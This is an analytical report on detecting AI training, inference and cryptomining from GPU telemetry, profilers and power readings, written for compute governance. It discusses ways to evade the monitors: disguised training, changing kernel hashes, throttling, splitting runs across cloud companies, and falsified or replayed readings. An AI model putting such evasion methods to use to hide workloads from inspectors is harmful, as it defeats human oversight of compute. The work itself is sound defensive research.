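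## Recognising undisguised jobs: MIT's challenge, cryptocurrency mining and per-kernel profiling

Researchers in the Perlmutter studies had to guess which jobs were AI because hardly any had a reliable label. Other teams ran programs they already knew and tested whether the readings could identify them. Their methods range from applying a few fixed thresholds to recording counters for individual kernels. In almost all of these tests, nobody tried to make one program look like another.

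### Fixed thresholds in KempnerPulse

The simplest classifier is a list of rules. KempnerPulse, a GPU monitoring dashboard from Harvard, puts each GPU into one of 12 categories every time the display refreshes. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* sets out the rules, which the software checks in order until one fits. The table omits the first rule, for idle GPUs, and the last three, for lightly loaded or mixed ones.

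| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Tensor-heavy compute | Tensor activity at least 50% and SM activity at least 60% |
| Tensor compute | Tensor activity at least 15% and SM activity at least 40% |
| FP64 / HPC compute | FP64 activity at least 20% and SM activity at least 50% |
| I/O or data-loading | Copying at least 40% of the time, or PCIe traffic of at least 1 gigabyte per second, with SM activity below 30% |
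| Memory-bound | Memory activity at least 50% and SM activity below 50% |
| Compute-heavy | SM activity at least 80% |
| Compute-active | SM activity at least 50% |
| Memory-active | Memory activity at least 40% |

These rules can't separate training from inference. The Kempner Institute describes "tensor-heavy compute" as either deep-learning training or large-scale inference. Prefill looks so much like training's forward pass that no threshold on a single set of readings could distinguish training from inference much better.

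The order of KempnerPulse's rules causes a different error. The software checks a tensor rule before the FP64 rule, so it can mislabel a physics simulation that multiplies 64-bit matrices in the tensor cores. On Perlmutter, 18% of jobs used both tensor cores and FP64 units, but the threshold for counting a unit as used was much lower there, so KempnerPulse would mislabel only some of those jobs.

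The dashboard can wrongly label decode "compute-heavy". Decode usually combines heavy memory use with little tensor work, but SMs full of waiting warps still count as active, so SM activity could easily exceed 80%. The memory-bound rule then doesn't apply, because it requires SM activity below 50%.

The rules also apply to only one refresh at a time. In the earlier example of a training step lasting 8.5 seconds, the label would be "tensor-heavy compute" for most of the step and then change for about a second while the GPUs finished an exchange. That alternation is one of the better signs of training, but the software can't use it. Still, the thresholds, which come largely from NVIDIA's guidance on efficient use, suit a researcher who wants to know why a job is slow. Anyone can also check by hand why a GPU got its label.

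### Naming the network from a minute of readings

A classifier can instead learn from labelled examples. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published readings from 3,430 labelled jobs in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* and invited other researchers to beat their results. The jobs ran on an MIT cluster with 224 GPU servers, each with two V100s. Every job trained a neural network, and the task was to identify the network from about 60 seconds of readings from one GPU.

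Nine of the 26 possible answers were versions of U-Net, a network that divides images into regions. The others included several image recognition networks, two small language models and four networks for data such as molecules. If each network's share of the GPU recordings matched its share of the jobs, always guessing the most common network would be right about 7% of the time.

The classifiers had seven readings: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, memory free, power, and the temperatures of the chip and its memory. None of these is a profiling counter, and memory used and memory free carry nearly the same information. The classifiers labelled one 60-second window of readings at a time, and each window contained 540 samples, or nine per second.

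Tang and colleagues took windows from the start, the middle and random points of each recording. The table shows the accuracy of four of their methods.

| Method | Uses the order of the readings | Start | Middle | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on 28 summary numbers | No | 81.8% | 93.0% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Random forest on compressed readings | Yes | 83.2% | 89.8% | 85.6–86.7% |
| Support vector machine on compressed readings | Yes | 82.1% | 80.8% | 75.3–76.8% |
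| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | Yes | 82.6% | 92.1% | 90.8% |

A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. The most accurate version reduced the 3,780 values in a window to 28 numbers. Seven describe how much each reading varies, and the other 21 how strongly each pair of readings rises and falls together. Shuffling the samples within a window would leave all 28 unchanged, so this classifier identified the network without any information about the pattern of training over time. The LSTM, which processed the samples in order, did no better on the middle windows, even though its score comes from the best point in its training and is therefore biased upward.

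Accuracy was lower at the start of jobs, probably because different programs load and prepare data in similar ways. In a test of another method based on decision trees, the three most useful inputs included variation in GPU utilization and variation in power. Tang and colleagues give the third as the relationship between GPU and CPU utilization, but they probably meant memory rather than CPU utilization, since the challenge's windows contain no CPU readings.

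The 93% may be too high for jobs the classifier has never seen. Many jobs used several GPUs, so 3,430 jobs produced nearly 18,000 windows, or about five per job, and the GPUs in one job do nearly identical work. Tang and colleagues put 80% of the windows in the training set and 20% in the test set, but they don't say whether they kept each job's windows together. If they divided the windows at random, a test window from a job with five windows would have at least one near-copy in the training set 99.8% of the time:

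1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998

The classifier could then score well by recognising the job instead of the network.

Rahman and Tajdari cite the challenge as evidence that monitors can tell AI from other computing. Its labelled jobs can't support that claim, because they include no non-AI jobs, and no inference. They suggest, though, that the basic readings differ a good deal from one network to another, even between versions of U-Net.

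### Cryptocurrency mining

Mining should be easier to recognise than a particular neural network. A miner runs the same algorithm repeatedly with slightly different inputs until one output meets a target. Each algorithm has its own mix of operations, and repeating that mix produces a stable pattern in the counters.

Cryptocurrency mining on a GPU should appear as high SM activity and steady power for as long as the miner runs. Most mining algorithms scramble data with integer and logical operations, so the tensor cores should be nearly idle. Each mining attempt is independent, so there should be little traffic over NVLink or PCIe. Memory activity should vary between currencies, since Bitcoin mining is limited by arithmetic and Monero mining by memory. A currency whose algorithm relied on matrix multiplication would break this pattern.

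Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (hardware performance counters), tested the idea on CPUs. They used two laptops with different Intel processors and recorded 28 kinds of event, such as cache misses and mispredicted branches, ten times a second. They ran miners for 11 currencies and 11 ordinary but demanding tasks, including video encoding, a molecular simulation, a game and a Skype call. They took 50 samples of 30 seconds from each program, leaving out the start-up phase.

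A random forest separated mining from the other tasks with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. It identified the currency correctly almost 99% of the time. Five-second samples worked nearly as well as 30-second ones. When the team trained the classifier on one Bitcoin mining program and tested it on another, accuracy was still at least 99.7%, because both programs have to run the same algorithm.

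The experiment shows little about false alarms from ordinary programs the classifier has never seen, because all 11 tasks appeared in both the training and the test data. None of the tasks involved training a neural network, although one used a simpler machine-learning method. The learned patterns worked on a second machine with the same processor but failed on a different processor.

Gangwal and colleagues expected the method to work on GPUs but left that for future work. Rahman and Tajdari provide some newer GPU data, which includes 185 runs of non-AI work, 36 of them mining. Their detector separates training from everything else, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well it would recognise mining.

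An operator without access to the driver would have to rely mainly on power readings to detect mining. Steady high power is weak evidence, though, because a busy inference server can draw nearly as much all day.

A miner could also change the pattern by running more slowly or doing other work at the same time. Gangwal and colleagues argue that this would make mining less profitable, since it reduces the number of attempts per second. That is a weaker deterrent for someone using hijacked computers, who would earn less but still not pay for the electricity. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) lists throttling, parallel work and the need for administrator rights among the known weaknesses of detectors that use performance readings.

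### Checking a model's size kernel by kernel

Counters for individual kernels give far more detail than averages over an interval, and can reveal the size of each matrix multiplication. *Wave*, sept-usc's code for a paper at the 2026 ASPLOS conference, uses them to check the size of a language model that someone else is running. A customer who pays for a large model could use it to check that the provider isn't serving a smaller one. The method can also test whether a model exceeds a stated maximum size, which might interest a regulator.

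Per-kernel profiling can tell models apart because a model's size determines how much arithmetic its kernels do and how much data they load. When a GPU decodes a single request, one of the multiplications in each layer of Llama 3.1 70B loads a 134-megabyte weight matrix for every token, while the matching matrix in Llama 3.1 8B is 34 megabytes. The larger model also repeats its pattern of kernels 80 times per token, compared with 32 for the smaller one. A provider that substituted one model for the other would therefore have trouble explaining the counter readings.

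The software searches for a model that would violate the claimed limit and still fit the readings, and the check fails if it finds one. The researchers tested claims about minimum model size with several versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, on two consumer GPUs and an H100. They set the claimed size 25% below or above the true one and recorded just two tokens per test.

A developer might try to make a model look smaller by splitting its large multiplications into several small ones. To test this disguise, the researchers also recorded 13 versions of a small layer with some or all of its multiplications split, and one version with none split.

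Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave uses 24 counters to identify families of inference work with 87 to 93% accuracy. The published tests cover checking a model's size but not identifying families, so the accuracy probably refers to the size checks. Rahman and Tajdari also report that Wave adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long, probably because Nsight Compute runs each kernel repeatedly.

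No service could profile every request, but a check on two tokens is short. If an inspector profiled one request in 10,000 and that request took 54 times as long, the average slowdown would be about 0.5%. But a provider who noticed the profiler could use the right model for that one request.

*ShadowScope* (2025) belongs to a line of security research that compares a kernel's behaviour, including its performance counters, with a reference from a trusted run. A large difference suggests that an attacker has interfered with the computation. An inspector could adapt this to a data center that is allowed to run only one inference program, because any other program should fail to match the reference. The inspector would need a reference for every approved program, and probably for every kind of chip, because the mining patterns transferred badly between processors.

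### Sampling one kernel in 10,000

Profiling only a small fraction of kernels is another way to reduce the overhead. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for chip designers, who want to know how customers' programs use their hardware. Each GPU profiles one kernel in every 10,000, using only counters that don't require rerunning the kernel. Combining the samples from thousands of GPUs running the same program gives a complete profile of it.

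The team measured the slowdown on an A100 with 154 AI programs. It averaged 7.55% when they sampled one kernel in 1,000 and 0.045% when they sampled one in 10,000. A tenfold cut in sampling would normally reduce the slowdown to about 0.76%. The larger drop might come from short programs that finish before the profiler samples any of their kernels. The worst slowdown at the lower rate was still 7%, in programs with short run times.

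Sparse sampling hardly distorted the results. Sampled histograms of memory bandwidth from 32 A100s had an average error of 1.12% compared with complete recordings of the same programs. The team had to simulate larger deployments. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs running 2,000 different programs, sampling took between 8 and 24 hours to cover more than 99% of the programs' kernels.

Penrose doesn't use the counters to identify a program. It uses the sequence of kernels instead, in four steps:

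1. Software on the user's machine records the order of 10,000 kernel launches and identifies each kernel by a hash, a short code calculated from the kernel's binary file.
2. It takes every run of eight consecutive kernels, including overlapping ones.
3. It condenses this set of runs into 100 numbers, in such a way that two programs with many runs in common also have many of these numbers in common.
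4. A server compares the numbers with those of known programs and accepts a match if the estimated overlap is above 85%.

This identified the right program about 95% of the time, but accuracy fell to 77% with only 500 kernels. The kernels in these programs lasted 30 microseconds on average, so 10,000 of them take about 0.3 seconds. The method should also separate training from inference, since the backward pass and the optimizer step need kernels that inference doesn't use, but McDougall and colleagues don't report that comparison.

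Reported counter readings cover eight large language models during inference, across 311 combinations of batch size, prompt length and answer length. In one run of Llama 3 405B, tensor activity was about 0.60 and memory activity about 0.22 during prefill, compared with 0.063 and 0.49 during decode. Prefill took up 15% of the active time, so tensor activity averaged 0.147 over the run, which is not close to its level in either phase.

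Under KempnerPulse's rules, prefill would count as tensor-heavy if SM activity was at least 60%. Decode would miss the memory-bound label by one percentage point, regardless of SM activity. The whole-run average would fall just short of the 15% needed for any tensor label.

The models also differed widely. The typical peak of tensor activity in prefill ranged from 0.64 for Llama 3 405B to 0.11 for GPT-OSS-20B, which scored low partly because it is a small mixture-of-experts model. A threshold set to detect prefill in one model would therefore miss it in another. Typical activity in decode, apparently memory activity, ranged from 0.06 to 0.55.

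Penrose sends these readings as a two-dimensional histogram, which counts how often each combination of tensor and memory activity occurred. Separate histograms for the two counters would not show which values occurred together. In the Llama run, 15.2% of samples had tensor activity above 0.3 and memory activity below 0.35, but an analyst who had only the separate histograms and assumed the counters were unrelated would expect 1.9%.

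The histogram leaves out the order of the samples. The Llama run had three periods of prefill, lasting 3.7, 0.2 and 0.2 seconds, but its histogram would be the same for a single period of 4.1 seconds. McDougall and colleagues discard the order on purpose, because the timing of requests could help identify a user. But a monitor needs the order to find the regular steps of training, so a training detector would have to collect data that Penrose is designed to leave out.

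### Detail, cost and the customer's privacy

Finer counters reveal more about a customer's work, but coarse readings can also reveal sensitive information. Rahman and Tajdari call their nine basic readings privacy-preserving because collecting them doesn't require access to a model's weights, training data or code. Five of those readings also appear in the MIT challenge, where a minute of similar data was often enough to identify the network a job was training, including which of nine versions of U-Net it was. A company might well consider its network design a trade secret.

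Sampling once instead of nine times a second might not do much to protect a job from being recognised. The best MIT classifier ignored the order of the samples, so slower sampling over a longer window could give similar results. Summaries can also leak information, and *InferNet* (2023) treats aggregate GPU profiles as a side channel, an indirect source of information, for inferring a neural network's architecture. NVIDIA's administrator restriction covers only the profiling counters, so it doesn't protect the basic readings.

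Penrose has much stronger privacy protection. It encrypts histograms so that a server can add them up without reading them, and sends them through a network that hides where each one came from. This protection depends on the server and the chip designer not working together. Hiding the source also limits Penrose's use for enforcing rules on training, because an inspector who finds a suspicious program has to know whose GPUs are running it.

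One of Penrose's privacy features would help somebody hide a workload. A developer can add a secret value when compiling a program, which changes the hashes of all its kernels and stops outsiders from matching them to known software. This matters little to a chip designer, who can treat the program as another anonymous entry in the data, but an inspector could not tell from the hashes whether it was a training or an inference program.

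An operator could collect low-overhead readings continuously and profile individual kernels only when a job looks suspicious. Profiling a job on one GPU would waste little computing time, but in a synchronised training run all the other GPUs would have to wait for the one being profiled. If profiling made one GPU 13 times slower for a minute, a run on 10,000 GPUs would lose about 55 seconds, or roughly 150 GPU-hours.

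Penrose's sparse sampling might also slow such a run by more than its average of 0.045%. The team measured that average on separate programs, so a delay on one GPU didn't slow any others. With thousands of GPUs sampling at random moments, nearly every training step would include a few delayed GPUs, and the whole run would wait for the slowest. Sampling the same kernel on every GPU at once would reduce the slowdown, because the delays would overlap.

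## A 2026 detector of AI training

Enforcing a rule that limits training requires knowing whether each GPU is training a model. The MIT challenge couldn't test this because all its jobs were training jobs, and KempnerPulse's thresholds can't separate training from inference. In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari published a classifier for this task. It uses only basic NVML readings, which every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides, and it labelled about 98% of 30-second windows correctly. Whether that accuracy would hold in a real data center depends on which programs the tests included and how common training is among the monitored jobs.

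### Nine readings and 1,404 short runs

The monitor records nine readings once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, SM clock speed, memory clock speed, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the job. None of these readings measures matrix multiplication or NVLink traffic, so the classifier has to infer the backward pass and the exchange of gradients from side effects, such as dips in power while GPUs wait for one another.

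Rahman and Tajdari recorded programs on nine GPU models from four generations. Three are consumer models, including a laptop chip with 6 gigabytes of memory, and six are data-center models, from the A100 to the B200.

| Kind of work | Runs | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | 180 runs of smaller models such as ResNet and GPT-2, 72 with copies of a model on several GPUs, 152 with fully sharded models of 7 to 70 billion weights, 42 with LoRA |
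| Disguised training | 421 | Training that the researchers altered to resemble other work |
| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, 49 of image classification, 39 of other models, such as speech recognition |
| Non-AI work | 185 | 65 scientific programs, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video, 34 idle GPUs, 14 others |

The paper reports 162 distinct workloads behind these runs, but its counts by category add up to 152 in one place and 149 in another. The discrepancy doesn't affect the accuracy figures, but makes it harder to know how varied the data are.

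The runs took about 65 hours of wall-clock time, so the average run lasted less than three minutes. The Llama 2 fine-tuning jobs that Vercellino and colleagues measured took about that long to load and set up. Many of the windows therefore probably show a program starting, whereas a real training run spends nearly all its time in a steady state. This could make the measured accuracy too low, because different programs look alike while they load, as the MIT challenge showed. The accuracy could also be too high, because loading may leave clues that a monitor started an hour into the run would miss. For example, one group of inputs describes how memory use changes in the first 30 seconds.

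Each run used one server with at most eight GPUs, all made by NVIDIA. The tests did not include servers that answer many users at once. This omission matters most for a cloud company, because commercial inference ordinarily runs on such servers.

### Two forests of decision trees

The software cuts each recording into windows and reduces each window to 166 numbers. Of these, 117 are statistics such as the average, highest value and spread, with 13 for each of the nine readings. Another 15 measure how closely utilization, power and memory use match their values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier. The rest include the trend in memory use, the strength of any regular cycle in power, and the share of time the GPU was idle.

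The version meant for deployment has two stages, each a random forest like the ones in the MIT challenge. The first classifies the work as AI or non-AI. If it is AI, the second classifies it as training or inference. A single three-way vote could label a job non-AI even when most trees voted for AI, because those votes could be split between training and inference. Separating the two decisions avoids this error.

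The first stage uses all 166 numbers, because absolute levels of power and memory help distinguish a large language model from a video encoder. The second stage leaves out the absolute levels. A power draw of 500 watts is 71% of the maximum for an H100 but 50% for a B200, so a rule based on watts for one chip would fail on the other. With absolute levels, the classifier could also learn to recognise the particular models in its examples instead of training in general.

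Relative measures avoid both problems. If one GPU spends equal time at 300 and 600 watts, and another at 500 and 1,000, their average power differs by 300 watts, but the standard deviation divided by the average is 0.33 for both.

The second stage may still have some access to the levels. Rahman and Tajdari list averages, percentiles, minimums, maximums and ranges among the numbers they removed, but not standard deviations. If the standard deviation was kept alongside the ratio, dividing it by the ratio gives the average. A forest can approximate that division by combining thresholds on both numbers.

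It is also unclear whether the 98% describes this two-stage version. The paper compares the forest with simpler methods in "the 166-feature space", which suggests that the figure comes from a single forest with all the levels included. The paper gives no separate accuracy for the second stage, which would matter most to a cloud company whose customers all run AI.

The classifier may make little use of the rhythm of training, although Rahman and Tajdari argue that a monitor has to follow changes over time. They base this on their test of 286 configurations, which found that arithmetic intensity alone can't identify training. The classifier's accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and 98.21% with 30-second ones, even though five readings can't show a ten-second cycle and can barely show one of two or three seconds. It therefore probably relies mostly on levels and short-term variation,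 much as the best MIT classifier did well without information about the order of its samples.

### New runs, new programs and new chips

The main test covered 26,496 windows of 30 seconds each. The classifier labelled 98.2% of them correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows as training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other windows.

Rahman and Tajdari got these figures by dividing the runs into five groups, training the classifier on four and testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until each group had been the test group once. They kept all windows from one run in the same group, a safeguard that the MIT challenge may have lacked. However, the training groups could include other runs of the same program, and usually would, because each workload had about nine runs on average. The 98.2% therefore mostly measures how well the classifier recognises new runs of programs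 in its training data.

The figure is better understood as an average over disguised and undisguised runs, with examples of most disguises in the training data. The paper introduces it as a baseline without disguised work, which can't be right, because the test used 1,396 of the 1,404 runs and only 983 runs in the whole data set were undisguised. At least 413 of the test runs were therefore disguised.

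Other tests held out more than the run:

| What was new to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The run | 98.2% |
| The workload, with undisguised work only | 97.6% on average |
| The GPU model, after learning from the other eight | 99.8 to 100% |
| The GPU model, after learning from a single data-center model, tested on another | Above 90% |
| The GPU model, after learning from a single consumer model, tested on a data-center model | Often below 50% |

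The 97.6% is the best guide to undisguised jobs that a monitor has never seen. It means about a third more errors than 98.2%. It could still be too high, because a held-out workload may closely resemble others in the training data. For instance, the inference runs included several sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5. The average also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed training.

When the classifier was tested on a GPU model left out of its training data, its accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models. For the ninth, the B200, it was 99.8% according to the paper's table and 99.4% according to its text. On the laptop chip, a classifier trained only on that chip reached 95.1%, while one trained only on other chips reached 100%, probably because its training data were larger and more varied. The held-out chips also ran many programs that the classifier had already seen on other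 chips, which may have made the test easier. Accuracy was lower on new programs than on new chips, so unfamiliar software is a greater concern for an operator than unfamiliar NVIDIA hardware.

The classifier had to be trained on several GPU models, though. When it was trained on only one consumer chip, it often did worse than chance on data-center chips. The test provides no evidence about AMD's or Google's chips, whose readings are defined differently.

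Deliberately disguising a workload lowers the detection rate, to 43% for the hardest family that the classifier had not seen during training. That figure assumes that whoever disguises the workload knows how the classifier works. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a disaster scenario, but *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a 2026 forum post, argues that it should be the normal assumption because states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector.

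### How many flags would be right

A false-positive rate of 3.06% sounds low, but its effect depends on how much of the monitored work is training. Out of 100,000 windows, the classifier would flag 98.9% of the training windows and 3.06% of the rest:

| Share of windows that are training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 53,406 | 1,408 | 97% |
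| 20% | 19,780 | 2,448 | 89% |
| 1% | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |

The first row roughly matches the paper's own data, judging by the 97.4% of flags that were correct there. A cloud company with a mix of training and inference customers might be closer to the second row. The third and fourth rows are closer to the situation of an inspector looking for a forbidden training run in data centers that are supposed to do only inference. Most flags would then be wrong even if nobody tried to hide anything.

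The false-positive rate for inference alone could be higher than 3.06%. About a third of the non-training runs were idle GPUs, mining, rendering and other non-AI work, much of which should be easy to tell from training. If all the false positives came from inference, and every run contributed the same number of windows, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.7% of inference windows. At that rate, in a data center running 1% training and 99% inference, only 18% of flags would be correct. The false-positive rate could be even higher on servers that do only prefill.

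The classifier gives a probability of training, and the operator can adjust the balance between missed training and false flags by choosing the threshold for a flag. If training makes up 1% of windows and the operator wants to catch 90% of it with 90% of flags correct, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.1%, a thirtieth of the published rate. The data are too few to confirm a rate that low, because 0.1% of the roughly 12,300 non-training windows is about 12 windows, which could all come from a single run.

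### From windows to jobs

Nobody has to act on a single window. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, classified five-second windows of an H200's electric current and raised an alarm only when the classifier flagged three of five consecutive windows. Suppose an operator applied this rule to Rahman and Tajdari's classifier and the errors in different windows were independent. The false-positive rate would fall from 3.06% to

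10 × 0.0306³ × 0.9694² + 5 × 0.0306⁴ × 0.9694 + 0.0306⁵ ≈ 0.00027

or about 0.03%. The rule would still catch almost all training. With training at 1% of the work, 97% of alarms would be right instead of 25%.

But the errors are probably not independent, because a program that resembles training in one window usually resembles it in the next. The published figures imply about 376 false flags. Non-training runs averaged 23 windows each, so 16 misjudged runs out of 537 could account for all of these flags. A three-out-of-five rule would then hardly help, since those 16 runs would still trigger it. Rahman and Tajdari don't report how the errors were spread over runs.

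Kimpson's classifier raised three false alarms in 28 minutes of ordinary decode and none in more than eight hours on an idle GPU. If errors were independent across windows, its window-level error rate of at most 1.5% would have produced about 0.06 false alarms in those 28 minutes. Part of the gap arises because each window overlapped the next by four seconds, so one unusual moment could affect several windows. Twenty-eight minutes is too short for a firm estimate, but even one false alarm per GPU per day would mean 10,000 alarms a day in a data center with 10,000 GPUs.

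For longer jobs, a monitor can add up evidence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, did this for simulated recordings of a data center's total power. They scored each five-minute window for signs of training and compared the score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run. If p is the share of reference windows with an equal or higher score, the window multiplies the evidence by

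1 ÷ (2√p)

A window that scores in the middle of the reference scores multiplies the monitor's running product by 0.7, and a window that scores above all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35. The monitor raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, so two extreme windows in a row are enough to trigger it, but one alone is not. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the monitor raised three false alarms.

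This method also assumes that windows are independent when no large training run is under way. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a persistent background load could break this assumption in a real facility, and they advise a verifier to calibrate the monitor on the facility's own data. Calibrating Rahman and Tajdari's classifier this way would require several weeks of readings from real customers whose jobs the operator can identify, with results counted per job.

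### Two explanations that don't fit the readings

Two of Rahman and Tajdari's explanations of what their classifier learned involve quantities it never received. They write that the first stage relies partly on sustained tensor core use, and that the classifier recognises the NVLink traffic of fully sharded training. Neither tensor activity nor NVLink traffic is among the nine readings, and elsewhere they list both as extra signals that DCGM could add. The classifier may have picked up related changes in power, utilization or PCIe traffic, but the experiment doesn't show which.

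Their energy argument has a different problem, which is that it compares training and inference over the same number of tokens, and power measurements don't show how many tokens were processed. They reason that the backward pass makes training use three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and that nobody can avoid this without giving up the weight updates. This is roughly true when inference means a forward pass over many tokens at once.

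Take a model with 8 billion weights on an H100 that performs 400 trillion operations per second and draws 600 watts.

| Work | Tokens per second | Power | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,300 | 600 W | 0.07 J |
| Prefill | 25,000 | 600 W | 0.02 J |
| Decode for one user | 209 at most | 250 W (assumed) | 1.2 J |

Training and prefill draw the same power in this example and differ only in the number of tokens processed. Decode for one user takes about 17 times as much energy per token as training, because the GPU reads all the weights for every token. The factor of three therefore doesn't hold between training and inference in general. It would be useful to an inspector who had a trustworthy count of the tokens a service had processed, since energy use far above what those tokens required would need an explanation.

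Power can still help a detector in practice. Rahman and Tajdari cite *POLCA* (Patel and colleagues, 2023), a study of Microsoft's cloud that found inference drew less power than training. But lightly loaded servers would produce that difference, and a company could shrink it by keeping its inference servers full.

### What other teams have found

No other team appears to have repeated the NVML experiment on its own GPUs. The closest equivalent is *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). It also used two forests, one to separate AI from non-AI work and then one to separate training from inference, and also left out absolute levels. The input was the current in an H200's power cables, recorded for five seconds at a time while the GPU ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. The classifier was 97% accurate on language models that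 were not in its training data.

The result is encouraging partly because Gargiulo and Kulp held out all recordings of a language model, which is a stricter test than holding out individual runs. Also, their inference recordings were forward passes, like prefill, at the same batch size as training, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising decode. It recognised training mainly by the quieter current during the optimizer step.

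But their probe took about 10 million readings a second, and even the slowest rate they tested was 38,000 a second. The result supports the idea that training leaves a recognisable trace, but it can't confirm that one reading a second is enough. Gargiulo and Kulp also misquote the earlier study, giving 98.2% as its average for unseen kinds of disguise. Rahman and Tajdari report 95.2%, or 92.2% including cases where the person hiding the training knew the classifier.

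A smaller study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, used power readings from a single GPU and a classifier that learned only from examples of Llama training. The classifier placed training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, close to those examples. It placed inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image recognition network, further away, and the older language model BERT near the boundary. Because the classifier recognises the training of one kind of model, a monitor built this way could miss a large run with a very different design. Rahman and Tajdari's broader set of examples is meant to prevent this.

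There is also evidence that such classifiers can fail under new conditions. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of their classifier, and Kimpson applied both to new recordings from the same model of GPU. One version labelled every window of prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of prefill but missed one hidden training run completely. Kimpson used a much smaller language model and a different sampling rate, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the original accuracy. It does show that a classifier's high score in one laboratory is little help in predicting which error it will make in another.

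Kimpson and colleagues tested a random forest modelled on Rahman and Tajdari's, using simulated power recordings. It separated training from inference perfectly. They then gave it five non-training loads, including a non-AI program with a regular cycle, a power controller that switched back and forth, and inference requests that arrived at a steady rhythm. The forest labelled all five as training every time. It used only power readings, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has eight other readings that might help it classify some of these loads correctly. However, Rahman and Tajdari didn't choose any of their types of non-training work for a training-like rhythm, so their false-positive rate doesn't show how often their classifier would mislabel such loads.

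All the NVML results also depend on unfalsified readings. Rahman acknowledges that software on the machine could falsify the readings in *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a description of a follow-up project.

### Runs split across cloud companies

Even a classifier that works on every GPU would not reveal how large a training run is. A developer could divide a run among several cloud companies so that no company sees enough work to report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a bank transfer into amounts below a reporting limit. The parts of the training run could run one after another, each continuing from the weights the last one produced, or at the same time, regularly exchanging updates.

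The proposed detection method first sorts jobs by size, using thresholds for the total number of operations, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, as does any job the customer declares to be training. A job above one or two counts as potential training, and a job below all three is cleared.

For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the first threshold at 10²⁴, because one run could consist of many smaller jobs. They would set the second threshold low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three to four years. Completing 10²⁶ operations in three years requires about 10¹⁸ operations per second, the full output of roughly 1,070 H100s.

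For each customer, the method then adds up the operations of jobs that ran one after another and of simultaneous jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total passes the legal limit, or the combined rate is too high, someone inspects the customer. The method requires cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and share records with each other or a regulator. Seferis and Fist consider that realistic because they expect fewer than ten companies to have enough hardware for frontier training. They haven't tested the method on real or simulated jobs.

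Rahman and Tajdari say that detecting split runs depends on each cloud company's ability to classify its workloads reliably, and they present their classifier as a way to provide it. Seferis and Fist require much less. They accept false alarms because they consider an unnecessary inspection better than a missed training run, and their thresholds don't distinguish training from inference. An inference service that runs 10,000 H100s at 10% of their peak passes 10²⁴ operations every 12 days, so every large inference service would count as potential training.

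The thresholds could first reduce millions of jobs to a short list of large ones, which the classifier could then help sort. Training would be far more common on that list than among all jobs, so a much larger share of the classifier's flags would be correct. If training made up 20% of the listed work, 89% of the flags would be correct, as long as the published error rates held for large inference services.

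Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the separate parts of a training run exchanged almost no data. Early experiments cut this traffic about 500-fold, but they used only four groups of eight GPUs and models of up to a billion weights. Even a 500-fold cut would leave a lot of traffic to detect. If the parts of a run on a 70-billion-weight model exchanged 140 gigabytes once every 500 steps, and each step took ten seconds, each part would send about 2.4 terabytes a day.

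*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman works, warns that newer methods could allow frontier-scale training on scattered hardware instead of in one large data center. An inspector would then have to judge many small groups of GPUs, each of which might look unimportant by itself. Rahman and Tajdari's tests on one to eight GPUs are closer to that situation than to a cluster of 10,000. However, their classifier would have to work without thresholds that first remove most of the harmless jobs.

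## When the readings cannot be trusted: measuring from outside the chip

An inspector monitoring a cloud company might use the same counters that the company uses to monitor its customers, but the inspector has much less reason to trust them. In a managed cluster, the company runs the driver and the monitoring software, so a customer would have to break into the company's system to change a reading. The inspector gets the readings from the company itself, which controls all the software between the counter and the report.

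Gargiulo and Kulp note that such software could report invented values or replay old readings from permitted work. The NVML detector's 98% accuracy on true readings doesn't protect against this, because the detector would identify the workload that the false readings resemble, not the one actually running. So an inspector needs either chip readings that the operator can't falsify or a measurement that doesn't pass through the operator's hardware and software.

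### What signed readings would guarantee

People propose three safeguards for chip readings, and each has a different weakness. One is signing, in which the GPU would sign each reading with a secret key stored in the chip. If the signature also covered a random number chosen by the inspector, the operator couldn't pass off an old reading as a new one.

| Safeguard | What it would show | What it would leave open |
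|---|---|---|
| Readings signed by the GPU | The values came from a particular GPU, and nobody changed them afterwards | Whether the firmware reported the counters correctly |
| Protected firmware | The GPU runs the maker's approved firmware | Flaws in that firmware, and physical attacks on the chip |
| Verified monitoring software | The program that collects the readings is the one the inspector examined | Whether the driver and GPU gave the program true values |

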